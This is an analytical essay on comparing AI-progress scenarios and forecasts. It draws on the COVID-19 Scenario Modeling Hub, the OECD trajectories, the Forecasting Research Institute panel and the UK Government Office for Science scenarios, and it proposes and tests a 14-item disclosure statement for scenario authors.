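Another way to make studies comparable is to agree on the assumptions beforehand. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, gave every team the same scenarios, whereas the IPCC's database gave climate modellers a common template but let them choose their own scenarios.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) describe how the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub worked in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. For each round, a coordinating group asked health officials what they needed to know and chose two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread. The group combined a low and a high value for each uncertainty to make four scenarios, which it refined with the modellers. Between four and nine teams then independently projected cases, hospital admissions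 and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. The hub combined their probability distributions in a way that preserved the differences between models.

Suppose the hub projects 10,000 admissions in a week and the actual number is 20,000. The model may be bad, or the scenario may have assumed more vaccinations than took place. To separate these explanations, Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the actual figures fell between the values assumed in a round's scenarios, as 75% vaccination would if the scenarios assumed 70% and 80%.

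They then selected the weeks in which a poor projection was most likely to be the models' fault. They dropped every week after a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to what had happened. These are the main results for the 14 rounds the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022:

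| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of assumptions that bracketed reality | 14 of the 19 they could check |
| Rounds overtaken by an unanticipated variant | 7 of 14, after 22 weeks on average |
| Real values inside the 95% interval, typical single model | 40–42% |
| Real values inside the 95% interval, combined projection | 78–80% |
| Error compared with assuming no change | 39–58% lower |
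| Error compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead | 41–104% higher |

Combining the models helped a great deal, but the combined projection was still overconfident. Its 95% intervals missed about four times as often as they should have, although the paper's abstract calls their coverage "near target levels". It also did worse than the four-week forecasts, but this is less of a failure because those forecasts used much newer data for most of the period. A greater worry for hospitals is that it projected an increase in only 24% of the periods in which numbers were rising.

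The method can't always separate errors in a scenario's assumptions from errors in the model. The scenarios assumed a range for how easily the Delta variant spread that included the actual value, yet the projections missed the timing and size of its wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because immunity faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. The teams had made their assumptions about both inside their own models. A cleaner test would rerun each model with the correct assumptions after the event.

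AI forecasters could copy the design. Several teams might forecast the task horizon at the end of 2028 in four cases: computing power growing at its current rate or half that rate, each with or without a licensing law. In 2029, an evaluator would see which case came closest to what happened and score the teams' forecasts for it. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes software that epidemic modellers already share for running such projects. But learning which team forecasts best would take much longer in AI, because this exercise would produce one result after two years, while the hub could score forecasts against new figures from every state each week.

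### What everyone may overlook together

An unanticipated variant made every team's projections less useful at once. An extra team wouldn't have helped, because it would have started from the same assumptions. The questions health officials asked also limited what the teams explored. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, vaccination featured in 11 of the hub's 16 rounds, two of which it didn't publish.

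After the Omicron variant arrived, the hub began using one of its two uncertainties in each round for the possible emergence of another variant that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues judged that no later variant invalidated those scenarios.

AI forecasters who share scenarios could likewise reserve one for a surprise, such as a sudden halt in chip supply. They could also let each team submit its own scenario. The results of these scenarios would be harder to compare, but the group would be less likely to miss something that only one team had considered.

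Shared scenarios can also show where people disagree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts to forecast American economic growth, first without a specified scenario and then under the same three scenarios of AI progress. Without a scenario, the median forecast for 2045–2049 was 2.5% a year among economists and 3.0% among AI experts. Under the scenario of rapid progress by 2030, the medians were 3.5% and 5.3%. The gap was more than three times as large, even though both groups were given the same scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy comes mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than of how soon such AI will exist.

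### The OECD's four trajectories

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues describe four scenarios for mid-2030. They interviewed experts, reviewed research and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They consider all four plausible and don't give probabilities, because they think the future of AI is too uncertain.

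In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. In Progress Slows, it can do clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, it can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, and in Progress Accelerates, it matches or beats humans in most or all cognitive work. Each scenario has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as an AI that reasons well but can't remember what it learns.

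The paper scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling objects, with 5 roughly equal to human ability. It also estimates how long a task AI could complete with a 50% success rate. These are the estimates for software in three of the scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
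| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doublings continue at the current rate | 24 days |

Readers have to account for some inconsistencies before comparing these figures with another study's. The estimates above use a 50% success rate, but a chart of all four scenarios uses 80%, which gives shorter task lengths for the same AI. The information cut-off is October 2025, but the starting ability scores reflect AI in late 2024.

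It is also unclear how long a "day" is. If 4 hours is double the starting value, the starting value is 2 hours. The paper reports that task length has doubled every seven months, which would allow eight doublings between October 2025 and mid-2030:

$2 \times 2^8 = 512 \text{ hours}$

That is 21 days of 24 hours or 64 working days of 8 hours. The published figure of 24 days therefore suggests that Hobbs and colleagues either counted 24-hour days or used a slower trend. If they counted 24-hour days, "24 days" means about three and a half months of full-time work, not the month the scenario describes.

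Whether a day means 8 working hours or 24 hours affects how close AI already is to these scenarios. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, which is three quarters of the 2 days in Progress Slows if those are working days, but only a quarter if they are 24-hour days. Progress Stalls is out of date either way. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, so AI had passed that scenario's 2030 figure for software before the paper appeared. Progress could still stall, but the scenario needs a new starting point.

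### The expert panel's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. They describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it. Most of the definition consists of examples:

| Scenario | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Handles about half of the freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help |
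| Moderate | Handles almost all freelance jobs that take 5 days | Do the dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance software engineers | Help in any home or factory |

None of the scenarios describes AI that hardly improves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that even the slow scenario includes a great deal of progress, and that making it the lowest option could push forecasts upwards. A co-author of the panel report replied that forecasters choose the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. His reply clarifies how to read the answers but doesn't rule out that the wording affected them. Testing for this would require giving another group a version of the survey with a stagnation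 scenario.

The panel's 23% for "rapid" is a predicted share of panellists, not a probability. The predicted share for "slow" was 28%, according to the corrected wording that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes.

To turn a predicted share into a probability, a reader would need to know how reliable the forecaster thinks the panel is. Suppose she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if it isn't. If she predicts an overall share of 23%, her chance of rapid progress is

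$\frac{0.23 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} \approx 4\%$

If she expects only 10% to choose it wrongly, she gives it a 16% chance. The panel wasn't asked for these figures. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal doubts that all respondents noticed they were predicting a share, and reports that one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. He recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a question about the panel for scoring.

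Karger and colleagues used the same three labels and came closer to this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. Economists gave average probabilities of 38.6% for the slow scenario, 47.4% for the moderate one and 14.0% for the rapid one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%. The expert panel's figure of 23% is a share of people, not a probability, so the higher number doesn't show that the panel is more optimistic.

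### The two sets side by side

The table applies the procedure to both sets.

| | OECD paper | Expert panel's scenarios | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What AI can do | What AI can do | Matches |
| Conditions | Policy and investment can slow progress | No condition on policy or investment | Matches |
| Last date | Mid-2030 | End of 2030 | Convertible: task length grows by a factor of 1.8 in six months if it doubles every seven |
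| Information cut-off | October 2025 | Summer 2025 for the panel; October 2025 to February 2026 for the economists | Close, but not convertible without asking again |
| Software | Task length at 50% success | Share of freelance jobs of a given length | Roughly convertible for the slow scenario |
| Robots | Scores and descriptions | Household and factory tasks | Convertible by judgement |
| Stagnation | Progress Stalls | – | Blank for the panel |
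| Probability | – | Predicted shares (panel); probabilities (economists) | Blank for the OECD |

Despite the similar names, the panel's slow scenario is behind Progress Slows in software and ahead of it in robotics. In the panel's scenario, AI completes half of all 8-hour freelance jobs, which is similar to a task length of 8 hours at 50% success. That falls between Progress Stalls, at 4 hours, and Progress Slows, at 2 days, though freelance jobs may be harder for AI than the tasks in METR's tests. Robots in the panel's scenario already do chores in some homes, while in Progress Slows they mostly work in controlled places such as warehouses.

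The economists' probabilities do not fit the OECD's scenarios, because the survey had no separate option for stagnation. Assigning 38.6% to Progress Slows, 47.4% to Progress Continues and 14.0% to Progress Accelerates would leave 0% for Progress Stalls, even though the economists' 38.6% includes an unknown probability of stagnation.

Both sets of scenarios range from AI as a useful assistant to AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work, but only the OECD gives stagnation its own scenario. The comparison doesn't show that the OECD is more cautious. The economists give rapid progress a 14% chance, the lowest of their three scenarios, but that is still plausible and so doesn't contradict the OECD paper. Because Hobbs and colleagues don't give probabilities, we can't tell whether they and the economists disagree.

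The Forecasting Research Institute could fill much of the gap by asking its panel for the probability of each OECD scenario, with an updated starting point for Progress Stalls. It has already returned to its own scenarios once, asking panellists in a later wave when rapid progress would arrive. Readers can compare those dates with other forecasts more easily than they can compare a predicted share of votes.

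## A disclosure statement, filled in and tested

Readers can compare two studies only if both disclose the same things. The 14 items below fit on a page. They are a synthesis rather than an existing norm, and each one borrows a rule from another field or responds to a case described earlier.

| Item | What the author writes | Rule or case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim type | Predictive, exploratory or normative, for each part that differs | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which its authors thought the less likely of the two |
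| 2. Whose view | The person or group whose judgement settled the dates, and who disagreed | The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians |
| 3. Dates and likelihoods | What each date stands for (mode, median or neither), with a probability or "none estimated" | Newspapers that compared a modal year with a model run |
| 4. Information cut-off | The last date on which evidence entered the study | The two estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, 1.7 and 1.9 |
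| 5. Last date covered | The date, and why the authors stopped there | EPIFORGE's item on the forecast horizon |
| 6. Conditions | Laws, policies and events that the scenario assumes or rules out | The accounting rule that separates best estimates from hypothetical assumptions |
| 7. Outcomes | Definitions of the main outcomes, and how to tell whether they have happened | Two definitions of full automation that gave survey dates 69 years apart |
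| 8. Funding and interests | Who paid, and what contributors stand to gain | ACCORD's items on funding and conflicts of interest |
| 9. Storylines | Candidates, discards and the reasons for discarding them | The Centre for Future Generations' published exclusions |
| 10. Level of detail | Time step, places and actors, with a reason; which details are claims | The fact sheet in the energy checklist |
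| 11. Models and judgement | Code, data and version; every override; what a language model contributed | Lifland's adjustments of 1.5 years in each direction |
| 12. Sensitivity | Which assumption changes the conclusion most, and by how much | Item 17 of the energy checklist |
| 13. Contributors | Who took part, and what changed because of them | ACCORD's items on expert panels |
| 14. Versions | What changed since the last edition and why; the next review date | METR's dated log of its measurements |

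Items 1–8 are the minimum and should be enough for a short essay. An institution whose study other people will plan around should complete all 14. "None", "not done" and "we don't know" are acceptable answers. For the coding story, the short version could read:

> This essay is a prediction and gives one author's view. In it, coding is fully automated in 2030, which is her median year. It uses evidence up to 30 September 2026. The story ends in 2032 because she has no view on what follows. It assumes no new AI laws. "Fully automated" means that people type or edit fewer than 1% of the lines of code that the leading AI company adds to its products. Nobody paid for the essay, and the author owns shares in a chip maker.

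### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* for officials in every department, so it is a fair test of the full set of disclosures. Its five scenarios are based on six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

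| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI progress slows in the top two scenarios, continues in the next two and accelerates in Take-Off. The statement below is filled in from the published report. "Found" means the full answer to an item is in the report, and "partly" means some of it is.

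| Item | What the report contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim type | The scenarios are "tools for exploring uncertainty" and "not predictions" | Found |
| 2. Whose view | The Office wrote it with two other government bodies, and it is "not a statement of policy"; no record of disagreements | Partly |
| 3. Dates and likelihoods | Likelihoods are "outside the scope" | Found |
| 4. Information cut-off | – | Not found |
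| 5. Last date covered | 2030, with a more tentative outlook to 2040; no reason for choosing 2030 over another year | Partly |
| 6. Conditions | No policy intervention by the UK government; where adoption is high, investment in computing accelerates and Britain keeps its access to foreign models | Found |
| 7. Outcomes | Descriptions of the lowest and highest score for each uncertainty; nothing for scores of 2 to 4, and no resolution criteria | Partly |
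| 8. Funding and interests | Only the reviewers' employers, who include Google DeepMind and IBM | Not found |
| 9. Storylines | How the Office cut 32 combinations to five for its first set; no such count for the new set and no list of discards | Partly |
| 10. Level of detail | Mostly an end state, kept "deliberately broad" so that every department can use it; no time step, and no labels on details | Partly |
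| 11. Models and judgement | "Multiple evidence sources and expert judgement"; no account of how the team arrived at each score | Partly |
| 12. Sensitivity | A list of limitations, but no test of any of them | Not found |
| 13. Contributors | 13 government bodies, 16 named outside experts and three kinds of change made after peer review | Found |
| 14. Versions | An annex that compares the new set with the first; no date for the next review | Partly |

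The report fully answers four of the 14 items, partly answers seven, and leaves three unanswered, including two from the minimum set. Another reader might mark one or two items differently, and the Office may well have the missing answers in its files.

The cut-off date would be the easiest to add. The reference list includes data updated on 28 April 2026 and pages that the team opened on 20 May. The latest task horizon in the report is 12 hours, for February, although METR had added a much stronger model to its chart on 8 May. With a cut-off date, readers could tell whether the team had left out the newer result or hadn't seen it.

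The list of contributors is already useful because it names Hamish Hobbs as a reviewer. He is the lead author of the OECD's four trajectories, which the Office cites. Both studies sort AI progress by whether it slows, continues or accelerates, but because of these links, the similarity isn't independent confirmation.

### Checking the answers

A complete answer in a disclosure statement can still be wrong. The report's claim type is clear, but its key findings include forecasts. The Government Office for Science writes that the frontier AI market "is expected to remain highly concentrated", but says elsewhere that readers shouldn't treat such findings as predictions. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article for civil servants, reports that "the government expects" this concentration and only later quotes the disclaimer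 about the scenarios. The journalist could hardly have described the finding differently.

The scenarios don't support the finding either. Power over frontier AI is highly concentrated in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, moderately concentrated in two others, and widely spread in Open Frontier. The Office's evidence annex documents how few companies lead today, so the finding is probably a reasonable forecast based on the current market, but it needed to be labelled as one.

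The answer on conditions has a different problem, because one scenario seems to include UK policy. The Office left out UK policy so that departments could test their own ideas against each scenario. But in Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes nations have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI, and the glossary lists Britain as one of the Five Eyes. The Office may have meant to exclude only domestic policy, but an official who wanted to test a proposal for such standards would still find them already in the scenario.

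Readers also can't tell which trend "continues" in the two middle scenarios. In its introduction, the Office reports that the task horizon for software rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is

$\log_2\left(\frac{720}{4}\right) \approx 7.5$

doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. In an annex, it gives a doubling time of about seven months "across many domains". At that rate, 4 minutes would have grown to only about 40 minutes by February 2026. The wider range of tasks may explain part of the difference, and two end points are a crude way to measure a trend.

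The choice matters because AI in these two scenarios completes tasks that take a person "a month or longer". Starting from 12 hours, the task horizon would reach a working month in early 2027 if it doubled every three months and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven, both well before the end of 2030. The Office rightly warns that software tasks differ from most work and that the scenarios don't extrapolate any single benchmark. But a department that reads "continues" as "at the current rate" may be planning for progress slower than the current rate, at least in software.

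Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but all five of the other scores differ within each pair. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth and reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy, and readers can't tell how much of this difference comes from market concentration, faster adoption or weaker cooperation. Changing only one score within each pair would have provided a simple sensitivity test, showing the separate effect of a factor such as adoption or cooperation.

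### What changed since the first set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the first set. The Office built it quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, dated it January 2024 and published it in April 2025. The title of the Office's newer report differs only in word order, so a citation of "the UK's AI 2030 scenarios" needs a year to identify the report. The newer report's PDF also has the old title at the top of its pages, and its annex on changes is listed as covering updates "since the April 2024 report", while the web version has April 2025.

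Both sets have five exploratory scenarios that end in 2030 and leave out new UK policy. The Office kept its five original uncertainties, renamed most of them, and moved constraints such as computing power from access to capability. It also separated labour displacement from adoption, because the old score mixed how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. It explains all of this clearly.

The scores are harder to follow. Four of the new scenarios have a direct predecessor, and the two sets share five uncertainties, which makes 20 comparable scores. Ten of them changed:

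| Score | First set | New set | The Office's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: distribution | 1 | 3 | Gives a reason for a change from 1 to 2 |
| Slow Burn: adoption | 2 | 1 | This is the lowest plausible adoption by 2030 |
| Open Frontier: capability | 3 | 1 | The scenario now shows a slowdown |
| Transformation Economy: capability | 4 | 3 | None |
| Transformation Economy: security | 5 | 4 | None |
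| Transformation Economy: adoption | 3 | 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
| Take-Off: distribution | 1 | 2 | None |
| Take-Off: security | 4 | 1 | It absorbed another scenario about unsafe AI |
| Take-Off: adoption | 5 | 4 | None |
| Take-Off: cooperation | 2 | 1 | The AI race is now a main theme |

Five of the ten changes have a matching reason and four have none. For the tenth, Slow Burn's distribution score, the annex and the scenario conflict. Some of the unexplained changes may come from the new definitions rather than a change of mind, but readers can't tell which ones.

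Two scenarios can also have the same score but describe very different AI. Slow Burn and its predecessor, AI Disappoints, both score 1 for capability. In AI Disappoints, the AI of 2030 struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close human oversight, while in Slow Burn it writes nearly all code. The Office explains that scores are relative to the AI that exists at the time of writing, so plotting the two sets on one chart would be misleading.

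The biggest loss came when the Office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, which was in the first set, open-source developers release very capable AI that few people use. It scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. The Office merged the two scenarios because they overlapped, and both do involve dangerous AI. But no scenario in the new set combines high capability with low adoption, although the Office lists that combination among its limitations as a real possibility. The new set also has no scenario in which open models match very capable closed ones. A minister who wants to prepare for either future needs the old set.

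The new set also includes a largely favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, with an economic boom, stable unemployment and mostly secure AI. The Office deliberately avoided such scenarios in its first report, because most of the experts it consulted thought that a good outcome would need government policy. The Office says the new scenario provides "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't answer the experts' argument. They may have changed their minds, or the shared safety standards may count as the policy they thought was needed.

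The new report also moves some dates without comment. In AI Disappoints, investors abandon AI in 2025 and set off a brief financial crisis. The Office now reports that external funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% that year, and Slow Burn has a market correction in 2028 instead. The first set listed several such turning points for 2025, and the new report doesn't record which of them happened. It doesn't mention the earlier workshops with 32 members of the public, who put safety above capability and liked AI Disappoints best, or any new ones.

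### A reviewer's test

Authors fill in the disclosure statement themselves, so a reviewer should check it against the scenario. A careful reader with no special knowledge of AI could probably answer the six questions below in an afternoon. The last column shows the answers for the UK report.

| Question | Sign of failure | UK report |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a date from the story. Whose is it, and what does it stand for? | The title, the story and the press release support different answers | Passes: all dates belong to stories without likelihoods |
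| What supports each general finding? | "Likely" or "expected", with nothing behind it except the chosen scenarios | Unclear for market concentration, because the finding doesn't point to its evidence |
| Think of a plausible future that the set leaves out. Why is it missing? | There is no reason, or the reason would fit any missing future | Fails for capable AI that few people use |
| Could two people who disagree about AI agree in 2030 on whether the main outcome happened? | They would first have to agree on a word such as "most" | Fails: AI "can automate most tasks" of a remote worker, with no list of tasks or source |
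| Which assumption would change the advice if it were wrong? | The authors name none, or only ones that change nothing | Passes in part: the Office says that adoption may not follow capability, but doesn't test it |
| Find one number that appears in several places. Does it match? | It doesn't, and no note explains why | Fails for Slow Burn's distribution score |

Someone outside the project should choose the date, the missing future and the number, because authors will tend to pick the ones they remember checking.

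When a report fails a question, its authors know what to repair. The UK report could fix the mismatched score with one correction and the missing future with a paragraph. Agreeing on what counts as "most tasks" would take more work, and the Office might reasonably decide that a stress test doesn't need that agreement. In that case the statement should include "we don't intend anyone to score these scenarios".

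### Objections

The minimum set takes eight short answers, which most authors already know, though someone writing an essay over a weekend may still resent a form designed for governments. The full set takes more work, mainly because of the discarded storylines and the sensitivity test. Discarded storylines are much easier to note at the time than to reconstruct from memory. A team that can't afford the test can write "not done", and reviewers need to accept that answer because otherwise small teams will learn to write something vaguer.

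People also fill in forms with boilerplate. The Government Office for Science describes its scenarios as "grounded in extensive research and expert judgement", which would be true of almost any institutional study. It is more informative when it explains in the same report that it separated labour displacement from adoption after peer review, a detail specific to this study. A reader can quickly test an answer by pasting it into another study's statement and, if it still fits, asking for a name, a number or a decision. Some boilerplate will still get through, because reviews of medical checklists found that authors report easy items more often than demanding ones.

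The complaint that a neat table makes speculation look like science is harder to answer. Nobody knows how AI will affect employment in 2030, and a statement with 14 confident entries could persuade a hurried reader that somebody does. Authors might also invent probabilities to avoid leaving a blank. The best protection is to allow blunt entries. An entry such as "We chose 2030 because the last report did" makes a scenario look less scientific, and readers are better off knowing the real reason. Nobody should treat the number of full answers as a mark of quality, either. The UK report answers four of 14 items in full, but a duller set of scenarios with 14 full answers could easily be less useful to a department.

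Even with these precautions, some readers will trust a scenario more because it comes with a form. This is a drawback, but it seems less serious than the present situation, where a well-designed website or a government crest can have the same effect and gives readers nothing to check.

People remember *AI 2027* because it reads like a story, and reporting a sensitivity test partway through a scenario would interrupt the story. Most of the statement can go on a linked page or at the back. The claim type and the meaning of the date should be given in a few words beside the title, because many readers, including journalists, won't look any further.

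Finally, authors may have good reasons to keep something back. Workshop participants speak more freely if nobody will quote them. A company may share data on condition that it stays private, and a detailed account of an AI-assisted attack could help an attacker. A government also has a reason to avoid giving likelihoods, because an official 30% chance of mass unemployment would be front-page news whatever the caveats. The Office gives a methodological reason for omitting them, that likelihoods can't be calculated under deep uncertainty, and there is no sign that politics played a part.

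Authors can still disclose that something is missing for any of these reasons, for example by writing "two companies gave us usage data that we can't publish, and the 2029 date depends on it". Readers can then discount the date or ask for an independent person to see the data. Authors can also publish their methods when their sources are confidential. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios, it interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, anonymised the transcripts and still described how it had analysed them. If a scenario's main conclusion rests entirely on evidence that nobody outside the team may see, authors should disclose that in the first line of the statement.

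### Who could ask for it

Journals could require the statement, but that requirement would cover few AI scenarios. Editors could still help by asking for it when a paper relies on somebody else's scenario, which would push authors to cite the version and claim type correctly.

Forecasting platforms can enforce item 7 better than anyone else, because they can decline to open a question that lacks resolution criteria. They can do little to enforce the other items. A platform receives the question "Will AI write 99% of the code at the leading company by June 2030?" but not the storylines that the author discarded. A scenario author who turned five claims into public questions would still gain a neutral judge and a set of competing forecasts.

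Funders can do more. A foundation that pays for a scenario can ask for a draft statement with the proposal and hold back the last payment until the final statement arrives. It can also pay an outsider for a few days' work to run the reviewer's test. It has no power over work it doesn't fund, and it may not want to publicise item 8 if it has a stake in the conclusion. If several funders used the same short form, authors wouldn't have to complete a different one for each grant.

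Governments are probably in the best position to require the statement, because they both commission and use scenarios. A department can write the statement into a contract and reject work that lacks it. It can't require one from an independent research group, but it can decline to base policy on scenarios that come without one. The Office could start by adding the missing items to the web page for its own set of scenarios.

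It could then ask the same of every department that adapts the set. The health department, for example, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. It treated high AI capability as given because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. But an official who sees only the health version will find no future in which AI progress slows, although two of the original five scenarios describe one. The department also dropped labour displacement from its list of uncertainties, although the workforce appears later as a topic of analysis. With two more lines, under items 6 and 9, that official would know which futures the department removed and where to find them.
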